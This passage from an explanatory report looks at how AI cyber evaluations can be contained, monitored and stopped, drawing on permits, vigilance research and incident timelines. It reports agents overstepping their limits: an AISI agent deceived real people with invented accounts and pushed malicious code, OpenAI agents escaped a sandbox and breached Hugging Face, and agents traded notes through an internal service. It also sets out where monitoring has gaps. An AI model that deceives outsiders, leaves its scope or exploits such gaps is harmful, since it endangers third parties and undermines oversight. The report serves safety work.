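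Anthropic's list does not specify who does each check or who gives approval. It does not require someone other than the sandbox's builder to verify the sandbox, so an evaluator could follow the whole list with one engineer completing every item.

### Permission to use the internet

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be provided by default. The institute is also building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges so that a test can have limited access. More broadly, it holds that containment should not depend on the model complying with its boundaries.

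The new rule addresses a problem that technical checks can't. On 7 July, three weeks before it discovered the incident, AISI had published an exercise in which its engineers used advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search finds connections that are open by mistake, but the one the agents misused was open on purpose. It would have matched the specification, so someone had to ask whether the test needed it.

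AISI's rule is about need. Anthropic also considers control when an outside evaluator wants an exception to give a pre-release model internet access. It works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. A good request would address both need and control by listing the tools or sites the agent needs, explaining why staff can't copy them into the sandbox beforehand, setting an end time, and naming the person who can cut the connection. OpenAI has also moved towards case-by-case decisions. CyberScoop reported that the company would assess third parties' requests to enable internet access for its models, along with the conditions for stopping a test.

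In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to cybersecurity, until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it had completed a first phase of security work and could resume most of its testing. Besides the technical changes, several AISI teams had worked together to improve how the institute makes decisions about risk during evaluations, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security agency.

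### A sample permit

The permit below is for a fictional cyber test in which a model with reduced safeguards has to find a flag in the simulated network of an invented shipping company. The permit uses the jobs set out in the previous section.

| Line | Entry | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 60 runs, at most 10 at once, to measure the model's skill at network attacks. Exact model version recorded. Developer's cyber classifiers off. | Run supervisor |
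| 2. Scope | Targets: the 12 simulated machines. Forbidden: all other systems, and contact with any real person. The prompt gives these limits as instructions. | Task author |
| 3. Hazards | Worst credible outcome: the agent reaches a real company's network. No other permit is open on these machines. | Run supervisor |
| 4. Task check | Solved today by the intended route, with the agent's own prompt and tools. The invented company's name matches no real website. | Task checker |
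| 5. Isolation | No internet access. One connection, to the model. Access keys kept outside. Accounts and files from earlier runs deleted. | Sandbox engineer |
| 6. Verification | Forbidden connections tried from inside the sandbox, and all failed. Results attached. Supervised sandbox testing completed for this model version. | Sandbox checker |
| 7. Cover | Monitor switched on. Responder answered a test alert at 08:40. Safety officer present. | Safety officer and responder |
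| 8. Issue | Risk accepted for Tuesday, 09:00 to 17:00. | Approver |
| 9. Acceptance | Scope and reasons for stopping understood. | Run supervisor and operator |
| 10. Hold point | Transcripts of the first 5 runs read before the other 55 begin. | Run supervisor and safety officer |
| 11. Handover, 13:00 | Live runs, open connections and unresolved alerts discussed. | Outgoing and incoming run supervisors |
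| 12. Hand-back | All runs ended, machines shut down, keys revoked, transcripts stored. | Run supervisor and sandbox engineer |
| 13. Cancellation | Hand-back checked and permit closed. | Approver |

The permit lapses at 17:00, and the operator ends any runs still in progress. It lapses earlier if anyone changes the model version, prompt, tools or sandbox, or if the safety officer or responder leaves without a named replacement. To extend it, the sandbox checker repeats line 6 and the approver signs again. The three-person team from the previous section could complete every line except the handover.

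The check on the company's name in line 4 comes from a real failure. In a test that the contractor Irregular ran for OpenAI, a fictional target's name matched a real website, and the model attacked the site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, describes the case and argues for keeping a "receipt" of each evaluation, so that an evaluator who finds a faulty configuration three months later can tell which tests used it. A permit with the model version and sandbox results attached would serve as this receipt.

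Thirteen lines may already be close to the useful limit, because an approver with 20 forms to sign before nine o'clock will not read them. HSE suggests that one side of A4 might be enough for a permit. It also advises employers to provide more authorisers at busy times, because permits can pile up at the start of a shift.

### Evidence from surgical checklists

Researchers have studied surgical checklists more thoroughly than industrial permits. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Like a permit, it requires several people to confirm the essentials at points where they can still stop.

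Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical safety checklist in hospitals in eight cities around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*). Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined what happened when almost every hospital in a Canadian province adopted one (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). Both studies compared patients treated before and after hospitals adopted a checklist.

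| | Eight cities, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, falling to 0.8% | 0.71%, falling to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, falling to 7.0% | 3.86%, falling to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

In the 2009 study, the death rate fell by almost half. In Ontario, the odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. There could therefore have been a modest benefit in Ontario, but not one as large as the earlier study found.

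Part of the difference may be that Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. In the high-income hospitals of the 2009 study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance, although complications fell significantly there too. Neither study compared its hospitals with others that didn't use the checklist, so other changes over the same period could have affected the results and contributed to the difference. The eight hospitals had also agreed to take part in a study, and their staff may have been more careful because researchers were collecting data.

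For AI testing, the most important explanation is how people used the checklist. The eight hospitals had local study teams who introduced it and trained the staff. Ontario's hospitals adopted it under government pressure and reported their own compliance as close to 100%. In a commentary published alongside the Ontario study, the surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed because staff weren't really using it. Urbach's data can't confirm this, since nobody observed the operations. But Leape's explanation resembles the finding from Sydney in the previous section, where nurses completed the required double-checks on paper but almost never did them independently.

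A later randomised trial also suggests that how the checklist is introduced matters. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time in random order, with training for staff. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

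Anthropic had a similar problem with sign-offs in its training work. In April 2026 it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, and required every repaired environment to be certified again before use. But it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

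The number of signed permits is therefore a poor measure of safety. Lines that require a result, such as a log of failed connections, are harder to complete without doing the work than lines that require only a tick. This is why line 7 of the sample requires the responder to have answered a test alert that morning.

A laboratory can't easily find out whether permits work by counting accidents, because accidents are too rare. According to SC Media's commentary, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. If runs were independent, a laboratory would need roughly two million before introducing permits and two million after to have an 80% chance of detecting that permits had halved the rate. Runs that share a faulty sandbox aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

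An easier test is to plant faults. A manager could occasionally put a deliberate mistake, such as an unlisted connection or an unsolvable task, into a permit or a disconnected practice sandbox and see whether the checkers find it before the approver signs. If they caught 14 of 20 such faults, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. That estimate is imprecise, but the laboratory could use it to tell whether its checkers were looking. Piper Alpha's managers had no such measure and assumed the permit system was working because nobody reported problems.

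## Watching a run while it is under way

A permit covers the conditions at the start of a session, but an agent may leave its scope once the runs begin. In a large batch, the first check is a monitor, software that reads each run and flags or blocks suspect behaviour. The responder then looks at the flag and decides what to do. Unless the monitor blocks it, the agent keeps working until the responder acts, so the damage it can do depends largely on how long detection and response take.

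### From an action to a decision

The delay between a problem starting and a stop taking effect has several parts. The monitor first needs a record of what the agent did. Some monitors check each action before the agent's software carries it out, while others read transcripts after the runs have ended, perhaps days later. The monitor then has to recognise the problem, which can take a while if each step looks harmless by itself. The alert then has to reach the responder, who must open it, read enough of the transcript to understand it, and decide what to do. If the responder stops the run, the stop also takes time to work.

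OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives targets for some of these steps. OpenAI's first detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text that the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough software, which examines the agent's actions, its reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

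An agent could keep working for an hour even if everyone met these targets. Still, the rule rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing the run, because a team that is still unsure after half an hour has to pause. Paging three teams makes it more likely that someone will answer, but each team may assume that another has taken charge. Making one named responder accountable for each alert would be safer.

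### The AISI incident of 25–28 July 2026

In AISI's incident, nearly all of the delay came before the first alert. The institute was testing agents on its cyber ranges with internet access, and it had no monitor designed to watch the runs live. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

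That agent found a public software project and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose.

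AISI's technical report includes a timeline of this run, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog. During the 34.5 hours it covers, someone publicly warned that the code was malware. The agent was still able to deny this and post a supportive review from a second fake account, so at least one outsider probably knew about the attack before AISI did.

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. This monitoring protected all of the institute's systems and was unrelated to the scope of the test. Some of the agent's traffic looked odd enough to trigger an alert, which was partly luck. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut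 off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on Saturday 25 July, more than two days before the alert. A monitor that caught the first action would have saved days, while AISI's staff would have saved at most half an hour by reacting twice as fast on the Tuesday.

Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, to find out what else had happened. The runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 590 hours to read them all. AISI informed the affected parties and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and found no evidence of resulting harm.

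AISI gives four causes for the behaviour: the agent's persistence; a hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made harder; the lack of instructions about the internet and manipulation; and open internet access without purpose-built monitoring. AISI says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It also admits that in several cases the attack narrowly failed because a person was vigilant, not because a technical barrier held. Those people were strangers who did not know they were part of a safety test.

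Two outside experts faulted the monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the summer's incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment reasonable practice but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Martin slightly overstates the problem, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had monitors, though these did not cover every test.

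### AISI's new monitor and its October analysis

In August AISI promised monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. By 1 October it had introduced this monitoring, along with the tighter network controls and redesigned evaluations it had also promised. Later that month it released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and choose which parts to investigate closely. Transect could shorten the time a responder needs to understand an alert, which a faster monitor would not do.

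Later research suggests the responder's job may be harder than it sounds. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July evaluation in simulation. As in the real incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly.

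According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to say, truthfully, that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks.

A responder who opens an alert at two in the morning may find a fluent explanation from the agent that its target is fictional. This is plausible because most targets in cyber tests are fictional, and a tired responder has an incentive to accept it and go back to bed. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make monitoring more difficult. The safest habit is to compare the agent's actions with the written scope before reading its reasons for them. If the scope doesn't list the target, the responder should stop the run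 before considering the explanation. AISI (2026) similarly says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Response times at OpenAI

OpenAI reports faster times than AISI's, but no outside body appears to have checked its figures. Business Today reported that in September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet because of a network misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

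| Delay | AISI, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From first unsanctioned action to alert | More than two days | Within 15 minutes |
| From alert to human review | Minutes | 3 minutes |

People at the two organisations reacted at about the same speed, but the organisations differed in whether software was checking for the right thing. The comparison is loose because any contact with the internet was a fault in OpenAI's training run, which is easy for a monitor to detect. AISI's agents were allowed online, so a monitor would have had to distinguish a legitimate download from an attack on a third party.

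OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from its July incident, in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With the new safeguards, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the recorded breach of Hugging Face. If staff had then taken the full half hour to decide on a pause, they would still have had more than 29 hours left before the breach.

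The replay shows that the software can recognise this incident. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so a good result on the same recording is unsurprising. The replay also doesn't test how people would have responded in July, when they would have been seeing this kind of alert for the first time, alongside any other alerts that day. The September incident is better evidence because the alert was live and nobody knew it was coming, but it is only one case, and OpenAI chose to report it.

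Coverage matters as much as speed. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and major training runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools. By August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by a kind of trial and error) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends this to every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring in August used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the monitored activity, though this varied a lot between workloads. A small evaluator may find it hard to pay for that much extra computing.

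### Anthropic's real-time classifier

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a good way to find common problems but often misses rare ones. For example, if three of a laboratory's transcripts record a serious breach and it samples 10% of all its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

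Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a human. This removes most of the delays described above. The responder's job is now to judge, after the automatic stop, whether the block was right and whether the run may restart.

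This classifier, as Anthropic describes it, would have had difficulty with AISI's July incident, because AISI's agents had internet access by design and never tried to break out. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to run a continuous monitor over the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. This practice suits the AISI case better, but it depends on a properly written scope. Nobody had told AISI's agents to leave strangers alone, so a monitor working from the same instructions might not have flagged the first approach to the maintainer.

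The incident took place on someone else's systems. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic believes its own internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but it is the company's judgement of its own systems.

### Why people watch badly

If monitors are imperfect, a person can watch as well, but studies of people doing this kind of work have had discouraging results. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, when British radar operators were missing submarines on their screens.

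In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had volunteers sit alone for two hours and watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. When volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline in this way.

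Mackworth's volunteers had something to find every two or three minutes, but someone watching AI tests could go months without seeing a real breach. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They seemed to learn that there was usually nothing to find, and gave up sooner.

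Some of those misses may have been slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment but let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder, more realistic baggage images, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Letting reviewers reopen an alert they have just closed would take little effort, but it will not solve the whole problem.

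Automation can make people worse at noticing what it misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while also catching any engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed. They caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. When watching the engine gauges was their only task, they did well in both cases. A run supervisor who is also launching runs, answering messages and fixing a broken task is in the same position as the volunteers who caught 33%.

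Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who had an automated aid in a flight simulation with others who had only the instruments. The aid sometimes gave no alert for a problem that was visible on the instruments. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

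Most participants in these studies watched simple displays, and many were students with no stake in the outcome. Reading transcripts is slower and more absorbing, and a responder may be an expert who knows how serious a miss could be, so the exact figures probably don't apply to AI testing. But the basic finding recurs in several quite different tasks, and there is no obvious reason AI testing staff would be immune to it.

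Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated flags on faulty training environments, though the company doesn't say how often. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on every flag. The reviewers may have been rushed, or may have seen so many false flags that they stopped taking them seriously. Anthropic expects to work with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise, which suggests that many of the flags were false.

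### False alarms when bad runs are rare

Most of the alarms reviewers see will be false, even with a good monitor, because very few runs are bad. Suppose a laboratory carries out 141,006 runs, roughly the number Anthropic reviewed after its own incidents, and 6 of them are bad. Suppose also that its monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On average, the monitor will raise 5.7 true alarms (95% of 6) and 1,410 false ones (1% of 141,000), or about 250 false alarms for each true one.

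In general, if b is the share of runs that are bad, d the share of bad runs the monitor catches, and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags, then

false alarms per true alarm = f(1−b) / (d·b).

Because b is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. The table shows what happens when the laboratory improves different parts of the system.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
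|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 5.7 | 1,410 | 247 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 5.9 | 1,410 | 237 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 5.7 | 141 | 25 |
| First monitor in the table, plus a second that rechecks its flags, catches 95% and wrongly keeps 5% | 5.4 | 71 | 13 |

Catching more bad runs barely changes the ratio, while adding a second monitor cuts it by about 95%. This is one reason to build monitoring in stages, as OpenAI has. The second monitor also filters out some true alarms, so the pair catches about 90% of bad runs instead of 95%. The last row assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they are built on similar models.

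Anthropic later ran a larger search of its records in two stages. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed all of them. It found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. At ten minutes a transcript, the same review would have taken people nearly 900 working years.

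The example's 1% false-alarm rate may be optimistic, because it applies to a whole run. AISI's July runs averaged about 1,700 messages. If a monitor checks every message separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, it will flag practically every run. To wrongly flag only 1% of runs that long, it could wrongly flag no more than about one message in 170,000.

People respond less often to unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. If only one alarm in 250 is genuine, responders who behaved like this would ignore nearly every alarm. Professionals with clear instructions would surely do better, but they would still learn that any given alarm is almost certainly false.

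The laboratory can counter this by planting practice alerts. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. In the example above, adding 75 realistic practice alerts over the year would raise the share of alerts that need action from 0.4% to about 5%. The laboratory could also time the responses, which it can't do reliably with six real incidents. However, a responder may mistake a real breach for a drill, so the procedure should be the same for both until someone has stopped the run.

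### How many people the alerts need

The number of false alarms says little about workload until it is spread over time. If the 141,006 runs take place over a year, the first monitor in the table produces about four alerts a day, which one person could easily handle. If the laboratory carries out all the runs in a week, it gets about 200 a day. The number of reviewers needed is

runs × flag rate × minutes per flag ÷ usable minutes per reviewer,

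where the runs and the usable minutes cover the same period. In another illustrative example, a laboratory carries out 10,000 runs a day, its monitor flags 1% of them, and each flag takes 15 minutes to check. That makes 100 flags and 1,500 minutes of work. Suppose that a reviewer can do four hours of careful checking in a shift, or 240 minutes, since the research on vigilance argues against counting all eight. The laboratory needs 6.25 reviewers, so in practice seven.

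This is enough to get through the work by the end of the day, but it doesn't guarantee quick answers. Alerts arrive irregularly, and if the reviewers are always busy, each new one has to wait. For a single responder who handles alerts that arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from alert to decision as roughly

s / (1−u),

where s is the average time needed to check an alert and u is the share of the responder's time spent checking them. With 15-minute checks, a responder who is busy half the time takes 30 minutes on average. One who is busy 90% of the time takes two and a half hours. A single responder with OpenAI's 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm would therefore have to be idle at least half the time just to meet the limit on average. Managers who see idle responders may be tempted to give them other work, which would bring back the divided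 attention that Parasuraman and colleagues studied. Urgent alerts can jump the queue, but only if the monitor ranks them correctly.

In a small laboratory, the number of staff needed depends more on the hours to be covered than on the workload. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, because the minimum of 4.2 rises to 4.9 if holidays, illness and training take up 15% of everyone's time. Keeping both a responder and a safety officer on duty day and night would take about ten people.

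A cheaper option is to let the responder sleep and wake them with an alert. This adds the time it takes them to wake up, find a laptop and remember what the test was about, which could easily be 20 minutes. That delay is probably acceptable if the agent is in a sandbox with no internet access and a monitor blocks actions automatically. Someone needs to be awake if the agent has open internet access, as AISI's did on that July weekend.

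## Stopping a run and deciding whether to restart it

A responder who has read an alert still needs the right to act on it. Hazardous industries tend to let anyone stop a job but only a few people restart it. US law has required this in offshore oil and gas since 2013. Anyone on a rig may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and whoever is told to stop must comply at once. Work resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the site decides the danger has passed, and the company must record that decision in writing.

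Stop authority is the recognised right to halt work at once without asking permission. More people hold it than hold the right to restart, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few hours, while a hasty restart can cause the accident that the stop prevented. One worrying sign can justify a stop, but restarting safely requires knowing that the rest of the system is sound.

Everyone with one of the eight jobs in an AI test, including a grader who is only reading transcripts, should be able to stop the whole session, but only the approver should restart it. Stopping an agent takes technical access, so each person needs a stop command that works from their own desk.

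### The range safety officer

On the main US rocket ranges, a range safety officer tracks each rocket and can destroy it by radio. The officer works for the range and has no stake in the mission. Before the launch, range staff draw lines on a map that debris must not cross. If the tracking data show that the rocket is about to endanger people beyond a line, the officer sends the destruct command, whatever the payload is worth. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the officer destroyed them 37 seconds later.

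A safety officer in an AI test needs written limits agreed before the session. For example, the officer might stop the session if an agent contacts an address outside the scope, obtains a password that nobody gave it, or leaves messages where other runs can read them. The officer can see all of these without guessing what the agent is trying to do. The officer also needs a switch that cuts the sandbox's connections and that neither the operator nor the agent can disable.

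Stopping an AI test loses much less than destroying a rocket, because staff can freeze the run, copy its machines, and perhaps continue it later. A safety officer can therefore stop a test on weaker evidence than destroying a rocket would require.

Software is now taking over the range officer's decision to destroy a rocket. In 2017 SpaceX began relying on an onboard system that triggers the destruction automatically. This removes the human delay, but the rocket can still take time to break up. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, that took about 40 seconds after the system fired, according to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. A test team should likewise measure how long its stop command takes to work.

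### Automatic trips

A trip stops a process without waiting for a person to decide. In many nuclear reactors, the protection system monitors four separate sensors and shuts the reactor down when two of them pass a limit, so one broken sensor cannot cause a shutdown or prevent one.

Anthropic's classifier, which blocks an escape attempt and ends the task, is a trip of this kind. Simpler trips could end a run when its permit expires or its monitor stops reporting. US agencies have since recommended shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, The Vanguard USA reported.

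Accounts differ on whether OpenAI has an automatic pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described OpenAI's new tools as automatically pausing a run if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own rule only expects the teams it pages to pause the run themselves, so under that wording the run would continue if nobody answered. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in its technical report of 26 August and said it was working on a way to terminate evaluations when staff don't respond quickly.

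Toyota's assembly lines have long used a similar default. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if the leader hasn't cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work station. Pulling the cord is a small step because the worker is only asking for help. An AI team could give its operators a button that works the same way, stopping the run unless a leader clears the problem within a few minutes.

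### Whether people use the right to stop

People often stay silent about danger even when they have the right to speak. In 2010, the RAD Group, an American safety consultancy, surveyed about 2,600 employees, who said they stepped in on about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. One common reason for holding back was that the other person might become defensive or angry. The consultancy sells training in how to intervene, so it benefits from a low figure.

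*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) reports a similar result from a survey of 1,751 crew members at a European airline. They recalled staying silent in about half of the situations where they thought they should have spoken. Their reasons included fear of damaging relationships and of being punished. Both surveys rely on memory, and people may prefer to remember the times they spoke up.

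Stopping work also has an immediate downside. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) titled their interview study *"We Can Stop Work, but Then Nothing Gets Done"*. An engineer who halts a batch of runs the day before a release decision will annoy people that afternoon. If the danger was real, stopping prevents the harm, so the engineer may never be able to prove there was a danger.

### Deepwater Horizon

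On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. Eleven people died. Both companies had policies that allowed any worker to stop the job.

That evening, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would suggest a leak. It rose repeatedly, reaching about 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, a crew member attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", an explanation the commission's experts rejected. The crew then repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow, and accepted the result. They went on to replace the heavy drilling fluid that had held the oil and gas down,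 and the well blew out less than two hours later.

Federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. Fear may have played some part. In a survey on the rig about five weeks before the explosion, 46% of crew members said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the crew had also persuaded themselves that the test had succeeded, so the authority to stop work would have helped only if someone had recognised the danger.

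The chief engineer testified that after the explosions, someone on the bridge objected that the crew could not use the emergency controls to disconnect the rig from the well without the installation manager's approval. The manager approved, but the disconnection failed. Managers on two platforms connected to Piper Alpha had kept production going while it burned, partly because they doubted their authority to shut down.

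### What makes people speak up

The 2013 offshore rule was one response to the disaster, but no controlled study seems to have tested whether it reduced accidents. Researchers have done more testing of ways to get people to speak up, mostly in medicine.

A short training course may not be enough to get staff to speak up. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. The workshop made no significant difference to how often they challenged a colleague. Participants said that uncertainty about the problem, respect for the colleague's experience and the likely repercussions had held them back. Getting a second opinion made speaking up easier.

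Changing the leader's behaviour worked better in a smaller trial. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others, then told them all to do something wrong. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the others. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from encouragement rather than discouragement. Students facing a stranger in a simulation may behave differently from employees who have to work with their manager the next day.

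For an AI team, the simplest remedy is probably for the run supervisor to start each session by saying that anyone may stop it, and to thank people whose alarm turns out to be false. Written limits should help with the uncertainty that held the anaesthetists back, because it is easier to say "the agent has contacted an address outside the scope" than "I have a bad feeling about this run".

### When stopping is worth it

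A team can work out roughly how sure it should be before stopping a run. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that stopping would avoid if it is, and C the cost of stopping. If the team continues, the harm it should expect on average is p × H. If it stops, it pays C whether the alarm is real or not. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pH > C, which means when

p > C / H.

Suppose that stopping costs 5,000 in staff time and lost computing, and would avoid 2 million in harm if the alarm is real. The threshold for stopping is then a 5,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.25% chance that the alarm is real, so a responder would have to be at least 99.75% sure that it is false to justify continuing.

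An unexamined alert from the previous section's example monitor had a 0.4% chance of being real. That is above the threshold, so the team should stop the run at every alert, even though more than 99% of the stops would be unnecessary. Over the example year, about 1,416 stops would cost 7.1 million and avoid 11.4 million in harm.

Pausing a run usually costs much less than ending it. If freezing an agent for 15 minutes costs 100, the threshold for pausing falls to 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000. The team can investigate while the agent is frozen. Better tools for pausing may help more than better judgement about alarms, because few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%, especially at night.

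The threshold also depends on whose losses the team counts. If 90% of the harm would fall on outsiders and a laboratory considers only its own share, H falls from 2 million to 200,000 and the threshold rises to 2.5%. The laboratory would then ignore many alarms that should have stopped the run. A safety officer with no stake in the result is less likely to make this mistake.

Some harms, such as a death or the release of a weapon recipe, have no sensible price. The team can still use the formula to work out how bad a harm would have to be to justify stopping. If stopping costs 5,000 and there is a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile if the harm would be worse than a loss of 5 million. People can often judge that without naming an exact figure. For the gravest harms, it is better to set a fixed limit in advance and stop whenever a run crosses it. US launch regulators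 similarly cap the expected number of public casualties at one per 10,000 launches, however valuable the payload.

Stopping runs can also distort the results. The runs that trigger alarms are often those in which the agent is most persistent, so leaving them out can make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a team starts 100 runs, stops 10 of them, and sees 30 successes among the other 90. Leaving out the stopped runs gives a success rate of 33%, but this is more precise than the evidence allows. If all 100 runs had finished, the rate would have been between 30% and 40%. The team should report that range and the number of stopped runs.

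That is a real loss, but it is often smaller than it seems, because once an agent has left its scope to look for the answers, the run no longer measures how well the agent can do the task.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the chances to stop

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The trouble started during training, with a task that the agent could not complete. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it, on an internal service that supplied software to the test machines. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. OpenAI's technical report and its public summary give these dates:

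| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
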